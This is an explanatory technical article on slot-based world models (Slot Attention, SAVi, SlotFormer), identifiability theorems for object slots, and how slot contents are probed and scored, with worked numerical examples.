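# Reading the properties of single objects from slot-based world models

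## How slot-based world models represent and predict objects

A world model is a learned model of how an environment changes over time and how an agent's actions affect those changes. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) formalizes it as a predictor $p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t)$, which takes the current state $s_t$ and an action $a_t$ and outputs the next state, the next observation and the reward. In many such models the state is a block of learned, unlabeled numbers.

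A prediction is hard to check when the model represents the whole scene as a single block of numbers. A person reviewing what a household robot is about to do wants to know about individual objects, such as where the cup will end up and whether it will hit the plate on the way. The block may well contain the answers, but information about the cup, plate and table is mixed together across all of its entries. The reviewer can decode the predicted state into an image, which helps, but the image does not mark which pixels the model treats as the cup.

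Slot-based world models store a scene as a set of K vectors, called slots, each meant to hold one object or the background. If each slot corresponds to a single object and the object's properties can be recovered from the vector, a reviewer can study one object, in the present frame or a predicted one, by examining one vector. How well these conditions hold depends a good deal on how the slots are computed. Most of the methods come from three systems. Slot Attention computes slots from a still image, SAVi carries them through a video, and SlotFormer predicts the slots of future frames.

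### One pass of Slot Attention

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method. A convolutional neural network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one location and its surroundings. The model then adds a position code to each vector, built from the location's distances to the four borders of the grid. The next step treats the features as an unordered list, so without this code it would have no direct access to each feature's location in the image. The features with their position codes added are $x_1, \dots, x_N$.

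The model starts by drawing K slots independently from the same Gaussian distribution, whose mean and variance it has learned. At this point no slot corresponds to any particular object.

Then the attention rounds begin. Learned linear maps produce a key $k(x_i)$ and a value $v(x_i)$ from each feature, and a query $q(s_j)$ from each slot. The dot product of key and query, divided by $\sqrt{D}$ where D is their common dimension, scores how well feature i matches slot j. A softmax then turns the scores into attention coefficients:

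$$\text{attn}_{i,j} = \frac{e^{M_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{i,l}}}, \qquad M_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\, k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j)$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the coefficients of each feature add up to one across the slots. One slot can get more of a feature only if the others get less, which Locatello and colleagues describe as slots competing. In ordinary cross-attention, the sum runs over the features instead, so each slot spreads its attention over the image without regard to the other slots, and several can settle on the same object. When Locatello and colleagues moved the softmax to the feature axis, performance fell significantly on both of their tasks.

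Suppose an image yields four features, two from a red cube and two from a blue ball, and there are two slots, A and B. The random draw happens to give A a score of 2 against each cube feature and 0 against each ball feature, and B the reverse. For a cube feature, the softmax gives A a share of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, about 0.88, and B a share of about 0.12.

Next, each slot collects a weighted mean of the feature values:

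$$u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} W_{i,j}\, v(x_i), \qquad W_{i,j} = \frac{\text{attn}_{i,j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \text{attn}_{l,j}}$$

Slot A's coefficients in the toy case are 0.88, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.12. Dividing them by their sum, 2, gives weights of 0.44, 0.44, 0.06 and 0.06, so 88 percent of A's update comes from the cube. Using a weighted mean instead of a sum keeps a slot that covers a large object from receiving a much larger update than one that covers a small object. In the experiments, the mean also made training more stable and the results clearly better.

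A gated recurrent unit, a small network with learned gates that control how much of the old vector is kept, combines $u_j$ with the slot's previous value, and a second small network can refine the result. Both networks process each slot separately, using the same weights. After the update, A resembles the cube's features more than it did, so in the next round its query matches them better and its share of them grows. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds. In their attention maps, the first round still puts parts of several objects into one slot, and the second already separates them. Training with more than three rounds slowed convergence, but running extra rounds on a trained model generally improved the result, most of all in crowded scenes.

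Assigning an object's features to a slot is called binding. In this scheme, binding happens again for every image, and any slot can bind to any object.

### From slots back to a picture, and the mask

The pressure to put objects into slots comes from a decoder that must rebuild the image from the slots alone. Locatello and colleagues used a spatial broadcast decoder. For their images of simple 3D shapes, it copies each slot's 64 numbers onto every cell of an 8-by-8 grid, adds position codes, and enlarges the grid to the full 128-by-128 image through a stack of convolutions. For each slot, it outputs four values per pixel: red, green, blue, and an unnormalized opacity value called alpha.

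The decoder handles each slot by itself, with weights that all slots share. Only at the end do the slots meet. A softmax across slots turns the alpha values at each pixel into shares $m_k$ that add up to one, and the final image is the sum of the slots' pictures $y_k$ weighted by those shares:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k \odot y_k$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Training minimizes the squared difference between $y$ and the original image, and no human labels enter at any point.

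Slots are convenient to inspect because each comes with its own picture and its own mask, the image region that the slot accounts for. A mask can come from the decoder's alpha shares or from the attention coefficients of the last round, which exist even in models without a decoder. The two masks can differ. In the video model SAVi, for example, attention masks outlined objects much more sharply than decoder masks did, but they showed artifacts on large objects. Anyone who reports a mask score should therefore say which mask they used.

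### Scoring masks: FG-ARI and mIoU

Two scores recur throughout this literature, and they forgive different mistakes.

The adjusted Rand index treats segmentation as a grouping problem. Take every pair of pixels and ask whether the predicted masks and the true masks agree on putting the two pixels together or apart. The share of pairs on which they agree is the Rand index, RI. The adjustment subtracts what chance would produce:

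$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\text{RI}]}$$

so that random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1 (papers usually print it as a percentage). FG-ARI, the foreground version, leaves out all pixels that truly belong to the background. Locatello and colleagues already scored their masks this way, though the label FG-ARI came later.

Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the number of pixels that an object's predicted and true masks share, divided by the number that at least one of them covers, averaged over objects. A perfect mask again scores 1.

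If an object covers 100 pixels and its predicted mask covers all of it plus 300 pixels of wall, the intersection over union is 100/400, or 0.25. The extra wall pixels don't affect FG-ARI, because it leaves background pixels out of the calculation. In the SlotFormer experiments, one baseline produced blurry predictions that assigned many background pixels to objects, and it had a high FG-ARI but a poor foreground mIoU.

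FG-ARI also ignores which slot holds which object, since it measures only the grouping. This is useful when slots have no fixed identity, but it is a weakness when a particular slot is supposed to hold a particular object, as a SAVi experiment described below shows.

Slot Attention is closely related to soft k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to cluster centers and moving each center to the mean of its points. Locatello and colleagues reduced their module to a version of that algorithm by removing the learned projections, the normalization layers and the recurrent update. On CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with up to six simple shapes, the reduced version reached an ARI of 75.5 percent, compared with 98.8 percent for the full module. Clustering alone therefore separates objects fairly well, but the learned parts improve the separation considerably.

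Clustering alone does not supply a notion of an object. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that the module does not distinguish between clustering objects, colors or regions of the image, and relies on the training task to push it towards objects. This sometimes fails. On Tetrominoes, a dataset of small block figures, one training run in five divided the image into stripes. They left that run out of the reported score, and it was easy to spot because its reconstruction error was much higher. The typical trained model spreads the background evenly over all the slots. When Locatello and colleagues trained five copies of one configuration with more slots than it needed, only one gave the background its own slot. A slot without an object is therefore seldom blank, and anyone inspecting the slots has to be able to tell it apart from an occupied one.

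### Why slot order carries no meaning

It would be pleasant if slot 3 always held the red cube. It does not, and the reason is a provable property of the module. Write $\pi_i$ for any reordering of the input features and $\pi_s$ for any reordering of the starting slots. Then

$$\text{SlotAttention}(\pi_i \cdot \text{inputs},\ \pi_s \cdot \text{slots}) = \pi_s \cdot \text{SlotAttention}(\text{inputs}, \text{slots})$$

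Shuffling the input features does not change the output, and shuffling the starting slots shuffles the output slots in the same way. This can be proved step by step. The linear maps act on each element separately with shared weights. The softmax divides by a sum over slots, which does not depend on their order. The weighted mean is a sum over features, so the order of the features does not matter. The recurrent update applies the same operation to every slot. Since no step uses a slot's index, the index cannot carry information.

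Mathematicians call the first property permutation invariance and the second permutation equivariance. The starting slots are drawn at random from a single distribution, so a second run on the same image can put the cube in a different slot. Comparing the slots with the true objects therefore requires pairing them first, which is called matching.

The symmetry also makes slots general. As a baseline, Locatello and colleagues replaced the module with an ordinary network that wrote its output into fixed, ordered slots, and its ARI on CLEVR6 was only 60.4 percent. Because the slots are all treated alike, their number can also change after training. A model trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects still segmented scenes of up to ten objects well when it ran with eleven slots.

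Some later models, including SlotFormer's encoder, start from a fixed set of learned vectors, one per slot, instead of random draws. The equation still holds, because it is about reordering the starting slots. But slot 3 now starts from the same vector every time, and the equation doesn't prevent it from coming to favor, say, objects on the left. Slot order in such a model may therefore carry meaning, but this isn't guaranteed.

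### SAVi: predict, then correct

Predictions about objects require information about their motion, which a still image does not contain. Running Slot Attention separately on each frame of a video does not keep objects in the same slots, because the slots start from new random values in every frame. *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (Kipf, Elsayed et al., 2021) introduced SAVi (Slot Attention for Video) to keep each object in its slot over time.

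SAVi runs a two-step cycle for every frame. In the correction step, Slot Attention updates the current slots with the features of the new frame, usually in a single round where the still-image model needs three. In the prediction step, a Transformer layer updates the corrected slots without looking at any image. The layer's self-attention lets every slot take in information from every other, which gives the model a way to represent collisions and other interactions. Its output is the starting point for the correction step on the next frame:

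$$\hat{S}_t = \text{Correct}(S_t,\ \text{frame}_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = \text{Predict}(\hat{S}_t)$$

The slot that held the cube in frame t is the starting point for the same slot in frame t+1. It therefore already resembles the cube's features, and attention assigns it most of them again, which keeps the cube in the same slot. Both steps preserve the permutation symmetry, so the slots still have no meaningful order, but the order set in the first frame should persist to the end of the clip.

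For video, Kipf and colleagues compute FG-ARI over the entire clip, counting an object's pixels across all frames as one group, so an object that changes slot halfway lowers the score even if every frame is segmented perfectly. On CATER, a dataset of simple moving shapes, Slot Attention applied frame by frame scored 7.3 percent and SAVi scored 92.8 percent. The gap reflects consistency over time more than segmentation quality. SAVi can still suffer from slot swapping, in which an object moves from one slot to another between frames, and Kipf and colleagues show a heavily occluded clip where this happens.

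In the unconditional version, the slots for the first frame start from random draws or learned vectors. In the conditional version, each slot starts from a hint about one object, such as a bounding box, a segmentation mask, or only the coordinates of its center. The hint identifies the slot's object, so slots don't need to be matched to objects. It also lets the user decide what counts as one object. In one clip of two toy fists, a single box around both made one slot track the pair, while a box around each made two slots track them separately, even though the training data had labeled the pair as one object.

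FG-ARI can stay high even when slots don't follow the objects assigned to them by the hints. On MOVi++, a synthetic set of scanned household items in front of photographic backgrounds, Kipf and colleagues applied the softmax in the correction step over the image features instead of the slots. FG-ARI fell only from 82.0 to 78.3 percent, but mean intersection over union fell from 54.3 to 11.4 percent because the slots no longer followed their assigned objects. The changed model would have been nearly useless for asking about a particular object.

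After the correction step, SAVi applies the broadcast decoder described earlier. The training target can be the video frame itself or its optical flow, an image that records how far and in what direction each pixel moved since the previous frame. Training on flow allowed SAVi to handle harder scenes. Without it, SAVi failed to learn meaningful segmentations on MOVi++, and its slots tended to settle on fixed rectangles or stripes of the picture. However, training only on flow may make an object's color harder to read from its slot, because the slot doesn't need color to reproduce motion.

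SAVi's prediction step is a weak forecaster because the training loss applies only to slots already updated with the frame in question. The Transformer layer therefore learns to provide a good starting point for correction, and its predictions never have to be accurate on their own. In the CATER experiments, Kipf and colleagues replaced this step with the identity function, which leaves the slots unchanged, on the grounds that the objects there do not interact.

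A picture and a mask let a person see what a slot contains, but they do not give its properties in words or numbers. Any procedure that does so is a readout. The most common kind is a probe, a small model trained with labels to predict a property from slots it cannot change. Kipf and colleagues built a typical probe that takes a single slot from the first frame, passes it through one hidden layer of 256 units, and outputs one of eight colors, one of three shapes and one of two materials. They trained it alongside SAVi but blocked its error signal from reaching the rest of the model, so the labels could not influence the slots. Locatello and colleagues also trained a version of Slot Attention to output object properties, but there the labels shaped the slots themselves. Success in that setting shows that slots can hold the properties when trained to, but not whether they would hold them without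 that training.

### SlotFormer: predicting slots that no frame has corrected

An encoded slot is one that the model computes from an observed frame, and a predicted slot is one that a dynamics model produces for a frame it has not seen. *SlotFormer* (Wu, Dvornik et al., 2022) introduced a model that computes predicted slots from encoded slots.

They work in two stages. First they train an object-centric encoder on videos from the target dataset, usually SAVi without hints. Then they freeze it, extract the slots of several consecutive frames, and train a Transformer to continue the sequence. Given T frames with N slots each, the Transformer receives T times N vectors at once, so it can relate any object at any moment to any other. With six frames of six slots, as in the simplest of their datasets, that makes 36 vectors. Each passes through a linear layer and receives a code for its time step:

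$$V = [G_1, \dots, G_T] + [P_1, \dots, P_T], \qquad G_t = \text{Linear}(S_t)$$

All slots of the same frame get the same code $P_t$. A separate code for each slot would have reintroduced slot order, and results got slightly worse when Wu and colleagues tried it. Another linear layer then maps the Transformer's outputs at the last N positions to the predicted slots $\hat{S}_{T+1}$. A residual connection adds the slots of the last frame to this output, so the network in effect computes a change to each slot, and predicted slot n continues encoded slot n.

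Because the time code is shared, nothing in the input marks slot 3 of frame 2 and slot 3 of frame 5 as the same object. The Transformer can link them only by how similar their contents are, which is presumably harder when two objects in a scene look alike.

To look further ahead, the model drops the oldest frame from its input, appends the slots it has just predicted, and runs again. The resulting sequence of predicted slots is called a rollout, and the observed frames before it are called the burn-in. Errors can accumulate because each prediction builds on earlier ones, so Wu and colleagues also fed the model its own predictions during training. They compared this with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct slots at every training step. On OBJ3D, where a sphere rolls into a group of still objects, teacher forcing raised the error of the generated video from 0.080 to 0.106 on LPIPS,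 a learned measure of how different two images look to people. They trained the model on rollouts of ten steps and tested it on rollouts of up to 44 steps on OBJ3D.

Two losses guide the training. The slot loss compares predicted slots with the slots that the frozen encoder computes once the real frames are available, averaged over K steps (K here counts steps, not slots) and N slots:

$$\mathcal{L}_S = \frac{1}{K N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{s}^{\,n}_{T+k} - s^{\,n}_{T+k} \rVert^2$$

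The image loss sends the predicted slots through the frozen SAVi decoder and compares the outcome with the real frame $x_{T+k}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_I = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_{\text{dec}}(\hat{S}_{T+k}) - x_{T+k} \rVert^2$$

The total is $\mathcal{L}_S + \lambda \mathcal{L}_I$, where the weight $\lambda$ is either 1 or 0 depending on the dataset.

The slot loss compares the n-th predicted slot with the n-th encoded slot, without a matching step. This works only if the encoder keeps each object in the same slot throughout the clip. If two objects swap slots in the encoder, or one object is split across two slots, the Transformer learns to reproduce the error. The targets are the slots the encoder produces from the future frame, not the true states of the objects, so this loss cannot add a property to the predicted slots that the encoded slots lack.

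Wu and colleagues observed that the image loss helps to preserve attributes such as color and shape but has little effect on the motion of objects. Leaving it out raised the LPIPS error on OBJ3D from 0.080 to 0.093. They had to leave it out on two of their four datasets because the decoders there took too much memory.

| Dataset | Content | Encoder | Slots per frame | Numbers per slot | Burn-in frames | Image loss |
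|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBJ3D | a sphere strikes still objects | SAVi | 6 | 128 | 6 | yes |
| CLEVRER | colliding shapes, some entering mid-video | SAVi | 7 | 128 | 6 | yes |
| Physion | realistic simulations of falling, rolling, containing and the like | STEVE | 6 | 192 | 15 | no |
| PHYRE | 2D physics puzzles | SAVi | 8 | 128 | 1 | no |

STEVE, the encoder used for Physion, is related to SAVi but designed for visually complex video, and it uses a Transformer instead of the broadcast decoder. It reconstructs even observed Physion frames poorly, so a reviewer learns less from looking at its slots than from looking at SAVi's. When the model uses SAVi, each step of a rollout produces a vector, an image and a mask for each slot, so the reviewer can follow one object through the predicted future without attending to the rest.

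SlotFormer lacks some parts of a world model as generally defined. It predicts a single future and cannot express that two outcomes are possible. It also takes no actions as input and outputs no reward. Wu and colleagues worked around the missing actions and reward for PHYRE, where the player places a red ball so that a green one will touch a target. They drew the red ball into the first frame, used SlotFormer to predict the slots for later frames, and trained a separate classifier to predict from those slots whether the attempt would succeed.

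## What can be proved about the contents of a slot

A probe can only recover a property that the slot contains. Slot Attention and SAVi learn without property labels, so the contents of a slot might vary by chance between training runs. Since 2023 several groups have proved identifiability theorems, which show that, under stated assumptions, every model that succeeds at its training task has slots that each fully describe exactly one object. The theorems do not determine the order of the slots or how each slot encodes its object.

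### Why rebuilding the image is not enough

Let $z$ be the true description of a scene, a list of numbers with one block per object. Let $f$ be the generator, the process that turns the description into an image $x = f(z)$. For a photograph, $f$ stands for the light, the surfaces and the camera. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, use one line of algebra to explain why images alone cannot reveal $z$. Take any invertible function $v$ and build a second model that stores $\hat z = v^{-1}(z)$ and draws with $\hat f = f \circ v$. Then

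$$\hat f(\hat z) = f(v(v^{-1}(z))) = f(z)$$

and the two models produce identical images from different descriptions.

Suppose a cup stands at position $c$ and a plate at position $p$ along a shelf. One model stores $c$ in one slot and $p$ in the other. A second model stores $c+p$ in one slot and $c-p$ in the other. Both can redraw every scene perfectly, but in the second model neither slot describes the cup. More images would not help, because both models would reproduce them equally well. To exclude the second model, one has to assume something about the generator or the distribution of the descriptions.

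### Two conditions on the generator

In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) restrict the generator and prove what they believe is the first identifiability theorem for objects. They assume a scene has K objects, each described by M numbers. The objects may depend on one another, as when cups appear mostly with saucers, as long as every combination of descriptions remains possible.

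Their compositionality condition requires that each pixel depend on at most one object. If $I_k(z)$ is the set of pixels that change when the description of object k changes slightly, then $I_k(z)$ and $I_j(z)$ must not overlap for any two different objects k and j. The sets may differ from scene to scene, since objects move.

Compositionality alone would still let one block describe two things. Irreducibility rules this out. Write $r(S)$ for the number of independent ways in which a group of pixels S can change as the numbers in one block change (formally, the rank of the matrix of derivatives). For every division of an object's pixels into two groups, the condition requires

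$$r(S_1 \cup S_2) < r(S_1) + r(S_2)$$

If a cup is described only by its horizontal position, its left half can change in one way as the cup moves, and so can its right half. The whole cup can also change in only one way, so 1 < 1 + 1 and the condition holds. If one block held the positions of a cup and a plate that move separately, the cup and the plate could each change in one way, and the whole could change in two. Because the block describes two objects, it would fail the test, since 2 is not less than 1 + 1.

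Now suppose that a model maps images to slots invertibly, and that its decoder also lets each pixel depend on only one slot. Brady and colleagues proved that every object k then has exactly one slot j such that, in all scenes,

$$\hat z_j = h_k(z_k)$$

where $h_k$ is a differentiable function with a differentiable inverse. The slot contains everything about its object and nothing about the others.

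Counting the available numbers shows why each slot must hold exactly one object. Suppose each of two objects is described by two numbers, and the model has two slots of two numbers each. Encoding a whole object takes two numbers, but if its pixels are spread over both slots, irreducibility means that the parts need at least three in total. The other object needs at least two more, which makes five, and the model has only four. So no object can be split. The two objects also cannot share a slot, because together they need four numbers and a slot has only two.

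This argument works only if the slots are no larger than the true descriptions. Brady and colleagues note that the theorem fails in its current form when the model has more numbers than it needs, as most successful models do. SlotFormer's slots have at least 128 numbers each, far more than a simple colored shape requires. With that much room, a model can encode an object twice or store information about one object in its neighbor's slot.

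### What happened when they trained models

Brady and colleagues also turned the theorem into a training objective. It adds to the reconstruction error a term called the compositional contrast,

$$C = \sum_{n} \sum_{k<j} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \hat f_n}{\partial \hat z_k} \right\rVert \left\lVert \frac{\partial \hat f_n}{\partial \hat z_j} \right\rVert$$

which is zero exactly when no pixel n responds to two slots. If the combined loss reaches zero, the model identifies the slots.

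They trained 180 models on artificial data with two, three or five slots. To score a model, they matched each slot to an object and used a nonlinear probe to predict the numbers describing that object from the slot. They measured the predictions with $R^2$, the share of variance explained, and subtracted the highest $R^2$ the slot gave for any other object. Models with both low reconstruction error and low contrast scored high, and models that failed to reduce the contrast scored worse.

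They then examined Slot Attention and two other architectures on images of two to four flat shapes. Each shape had five properties, and each slot had 16 numbers. The score again tended to rise as the two quantities fell. But the subtracted part stayed above zero, so the slots carried some information about other objects, though the decoder presumably did not use it. Masks would not reveal this. A person who reads the plate's position out of the cup's slot may conclude that the model confuses the two objects, even though its picture of the cup is correct.

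### Additive decoders

Lachapelle and colleagues asked less of the image. Their decoder is additive, meaning that it draws one picture per block and sums the pictures:

$$f(z) = \sum_{B} f^{(B)}(z_B)$$

The theorem allows two objects to affect the same pixel, provided that the generator is additive, meaning that it sums their contributions. Every twice-differentiable generator that satisfies Brady's compositionality is additive, but some additive generators are not compositional. The images must also depend on the latent variables in a sufficiently nonlinear way. If the dependence were linear, the model that stores $c+p$ and $c-p$ would also be additive, and the theorem could not exclude it. Under these conditions, an additive model that perfectly reconstructs the images recovers each object's block of latent variables, up to the order of the blocks and an invertible function on each.

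The theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues assumes much less about which scenes occur. Brady and colleagues had assumed that every combination of descriptions is possible. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) relaxed this to a convex region, where every scene "between" two possible scenes is also possible. Solid objects violate even this weaker assumption. If one scene has the cup on the left and the plate on the right, and another has them swapped, then in the scene halfway between, both are in the same place. Lachapelle and colleagues allow the region to have almost any shape.

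The usual decoder for Slot Attention is not additive, because its softmax makes each slot's share of a pixel depend on the other slots. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the additive decoder as an approximation that may still explain why the usual one works.

### Reflections and partial occlusion

Additive generators cannot describe a cup that hides part of a plate, because the cup's color replaces the plate's color instead of adding to it. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) extended the theory beyond additive generators by grading how strongly two objects interact in an image. At order zero, no pixel responds to both objects. At order one, a pixel may respond to both, but its response to the cup does not depend on the plate. At order two, the plate may alter the pixel's response to the cup, but only in a limited way. Their theorem requires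 the parts of one object to interact at a higher order than separate objects do, and they proved it for interactions between objects up to order two. The 2023 result of Brady's group is the order-zero case, and the result of Lachapelle and colleagues is the order-one case.

At order two, the generator is a sum of separate pictures plus low-degree polynomial terms that combine different slots. This form suits a faint reflection better than the hard edge of an opaque object, where a small movement switches a pixel from one object to the other.

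Their experiment shows a drawback of restrictive decoders. On CLEVR6, whose shiny objects reflect one another, they scored how exclusively each pixel depended on one slot. Slot Attention with the broadcast decoder scored 95.3 percent but failed to draw the reflections. A Transformer trained with penalties on slot interactions and on the amount of information stored drew them and scored 83.8 percent. Without the penalties, the Transformer scored 54.8 percent, and on a simpler dataset it often encoded one object in several slots. An observer who wants well-separated slots may therefore have to accept a model that leaves out some visible details.

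Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) come closer to handling occlusion in *Mechanistic Independence*. One of their theorems allows two objects to influence overlapping sets of pixels, which they say covers partial occlusion, shadows and reflections. For any number in one object's description and any number in another's, neither number's set of affected pixels may contain the other's. The learned decoder must also have no more pixel-to-number dependencies than the true generator. The theorem does not cover a fully hidden object, because changing its description alters no pixels. No method can recover such an object's position from that one image, though earlier frames of a video may show it.

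### A guarantee that suits linear probes

In *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024) put the restriction on the slots instead, partly to avoid computing the compositional contrast. They estimate that this computation takes at least 125 gigabytes of graphics memory for a network of only 500,000 parameters.

In this version of Slot Attention, each round fits K Gaussian distributions to the image's features. The model computes the probability that each Gaussian produced each feature, then updates every Gaussian's mean, variance and weight. Each slot is therefore a distribution. A slot that accounts for almost no features ends with a weight near zero, so an observer can spot empty slots. Pooling the Gaussians from all images gives one large mixture, which serves as the assumed distribution of slots. The decoder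 must be piecewise affine, as networks with LeakyReLU units are, and one-to-one in a weak technical sense.

Kori and colleagues proved that two such models that fit the same images differ only by the order of their slots and one affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a shift. A linear probe can compensate for an affine map, so it would reach the same accuracy when trained on either model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this accuracy is high. Position is linearly readable only if the true coordinates fit the model's assumptions, up to an affine map.

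On CLEVR and ObjectsRoom, where they did not observe the true properties, they trained several copies of the model and compared slots after matching and affine alignment. The average correlation was 0.61 on CLEVR and 0.59 on ObjectsRoom, well short of the 1 that perfect identifiability would give. Ordinary Slot Attention scored 0.56 and 0.46. On a two-dimensional toy problem, their method reached 0.93.

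### Present does not mean linearly readable

Outside the setting of Kori and colleagues, the function $h_k$ can be any smooth invertible map. A slot may store the cup's distance and direction from a corner of the image instead of its horizontal and vertical coordinates, or blend its size with its color. Lachapelle and colleagues use two moving balls to show that a model can separate objects completely and still represent each one's position in a different basis.

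Suppose a coordinate $z$ is uniform on $[-1, 1]$ and the slot stores $s = z^3$. Each value of s belongs to exactly one z, and taking the cube root returns it, so the slot has lost nothing. A linear probe has to predict z as $a s + b$. By symmetry the best b is zero, and the best slope is

$$a = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z s]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z^4]}{\mathbb{E}[z^6]} = \frac{1/5}{1/7} = 1.4$$

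Its accuracy is

$$R^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z s]^2}{\mathbb{E}[z^2]\,\mathbb{E}[s^2]} = \frac{(1/5)^2}{(1/3)(1/7)} = \frac{21}{25} = 0.84$$

The typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.23 on an axis of length 2, or about 15 pixels in an image 128 pixels wide. At the right-hand edge, where z is 1, the probe's answer is 1.4, which lies outside the picture. A probe flexible enough to learn a cube root would make no error at all. If the slot stored $z^{11}$, the linear score would fall to 0.41, again with nothing lost. (Strictly, the theorem of Brady and colleagues excludes $z^3$, because the cube root has infinite slope at zero. Storing $z^3 + 0.01z$ satisfies the theorem and still gives 0.84.)

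A poor linear score is therefore weak evidence that a slot lacks a property. A good score from a flexible probe is better evidence that the property is present, though such a probe also does more of the computation. Both kinds of probe need labels, because the theorems do not establish what the numbers in a slot represent. The theorems also allow a different $h_k$ for each slot, which would require a separate probe for each. In Slot Attention, one probe can reasonably work for all slots because, as Locatello and colleagues put it, they use a common format.

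### Where real scenes and trained networks depart from the theorems

Ordinary scenes break several of the assumptions at once. Glass, mirrors and the borders where one object covers another make single pixels depend on two objects. Two indistinguishable objects make the generator non-invertible, because swapping them leaves the image unchanged. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that any generator that ignores the order of its slots, as is usual, has the same problem. Lachapelle and colleagues also leave out scenes with a varying number of objects.

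The theorems treat a description as a set of continuous numbers, which suits size and position but not categories such as "cube or ball". Lachapelle and colleagues note that a purely discrete description violates the theorems' conditions. The theorems also do not cover velocity or predicted slots, because they deal with single images.

Finally, the theorems concern an ideal optimum. Brady and colleagues require their combined loss to equal zero, and Lachapelle and colleagues require exact reconstruction. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026), which proves a related result for hidden causal variables instead of slots, also assumes perfect reconstruction. Training stops at a small positive loss, and the theorems as stated do not bound how far a trained network's slots may differ from the true descriptions. STEVE reconstructs even observed frames poorly on Physion, so the premise fails there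 and only measurement can show what its slots contain.

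## How a property is read from a slot and scored

The theorems leave open what the slots of a real, imperfectly trained network contain, and researchers usually find out with a probe. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, follow a routine that is now standard. They trained Slot Attention and three other object-centric models on images without labels and froze them. They then trained a probe $f$ that takes a single slot $z_k$ and outputs a guess at every property of one object:

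$$\hat y_k = f(z_k)$$

For a CLEVR object, the probe outputs two coordinates and a probability for each possible color, shape, material and size. One probe reads every slot with the same weights, which relies on the slots sharing a format. Dittadi and colleagues trained each probe on 10,000 images, used another 1,000 to decide when to stop training, and scored it on 2,000 images held out from both the probe and the frozen model.

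Training requires a correct answer for each slot, but nothing marks which object a slot holds. The routine therefore computes a cost $\ell$ for every combination of slot and object. Numerical properties contribute their squared error, and categories contribute the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the right answer. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total cost. With M objects and at least as many slots, it solves

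$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell\left(\hat y_{\pi(m)},\, y_m\right)$$

where $\pi$ gives each object m a different slot. Seven slots and six objects allow 5,040 pairings, and the algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. If there are fewer slots than objects, some objects get no slot. As *Neural Slot Interpreters* (2024) points out, the method assumes that every slot contains a single object. The algorithm returns a one-to-one pairing even when that is false.

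Once the pairs are fixed, the score for a category is accuracy, the share of paired objects for which the probe's top answer is right. The score for a number is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (y_m - \hat y_m)^2}{\sum_m (y_m - \bar y)^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the average true value and both sums run over all paired objects in the test images.

### A red cube and a blue sphere

Suppose a scene contains a red cube at (1.0, 2.0) and a blue sphere at (3.0, 1.0), and the model has three slots. The probe outputs a position and a color, which can be red or blue. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and true positions plus the negative log probability of the true color.

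| Slot | What the probe outputs | Cost with the cube | Cost with the sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.1, 2.0), red 0.9 | 0.010 + 0.105 = 0.115 | 4.610 + 2.303 = 6.913 |
| B | (2.9, 1.2), blue 0.8 | 4.250 + 1.609 = 5.859 | 0.050 + 0.223 = 0.273 |
| C | (1.0, 1.7), red 0.6 | 0.090 + 0.511 = 0.601 | 4.490 + 0.916 = 5.406 |

There are six ways to give the two objects different slots. The assignment with the lowest total, about 0.39, pairs slot A with the cube and slot B with the sphere. The next best gives the cube to slot C and has a total of 0.87.

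Both predicted colors are right, so the accuracy is 100 percent. For the horizontal coordinate, both errors are 0.1 and the true values are 2.0 apart, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.99. For the vertical coordinate, the errors are 0 and 0.2 and the true values are 1.0 apart, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.92. Because $R^2$ measures errors relative to the spread of the true values, it can't be converted into a distance without knowing that spread.

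None of these scores depend on slot C, so they would be the same if the probe had read C as blue at (9.0, 9.0). C may well hold part of the cube, a fault discussed below under split objects. A person inspecting the model has no list of true objects to pair with the slots, so they see two red objects where there is one.

Some scores do count the extra slot. In the experiment where labels shaped the slots, Locatello and colleagues also trained the network to output a presence score between 0 and 1 for each slot. They counted a prediction as correct only if its shape, material, color and size were all right and its position was within a set distance of the true one. They then computed average precision, a detection score that falls when confident predictions are wrong. With a distance limit of 0.5, the predictions from A and C could both match the cube, but only one would count as correct, and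 the other would lower average precision unless its presence score was low. On axes running from -3 to 3, average precision fell from 94.3 percent with no limit to 56.0 percent with a limit of 0.5 and 10.8 percent with a limit of 0.25.

*Adaptive Slot Attention* (2024) introduced a model that chooses how many slots to keep for each image, and it reports precision and recall for color. In the example, two of three readings belong to a real object, so precision is 0.67. Recall is 1 because no object is missing.

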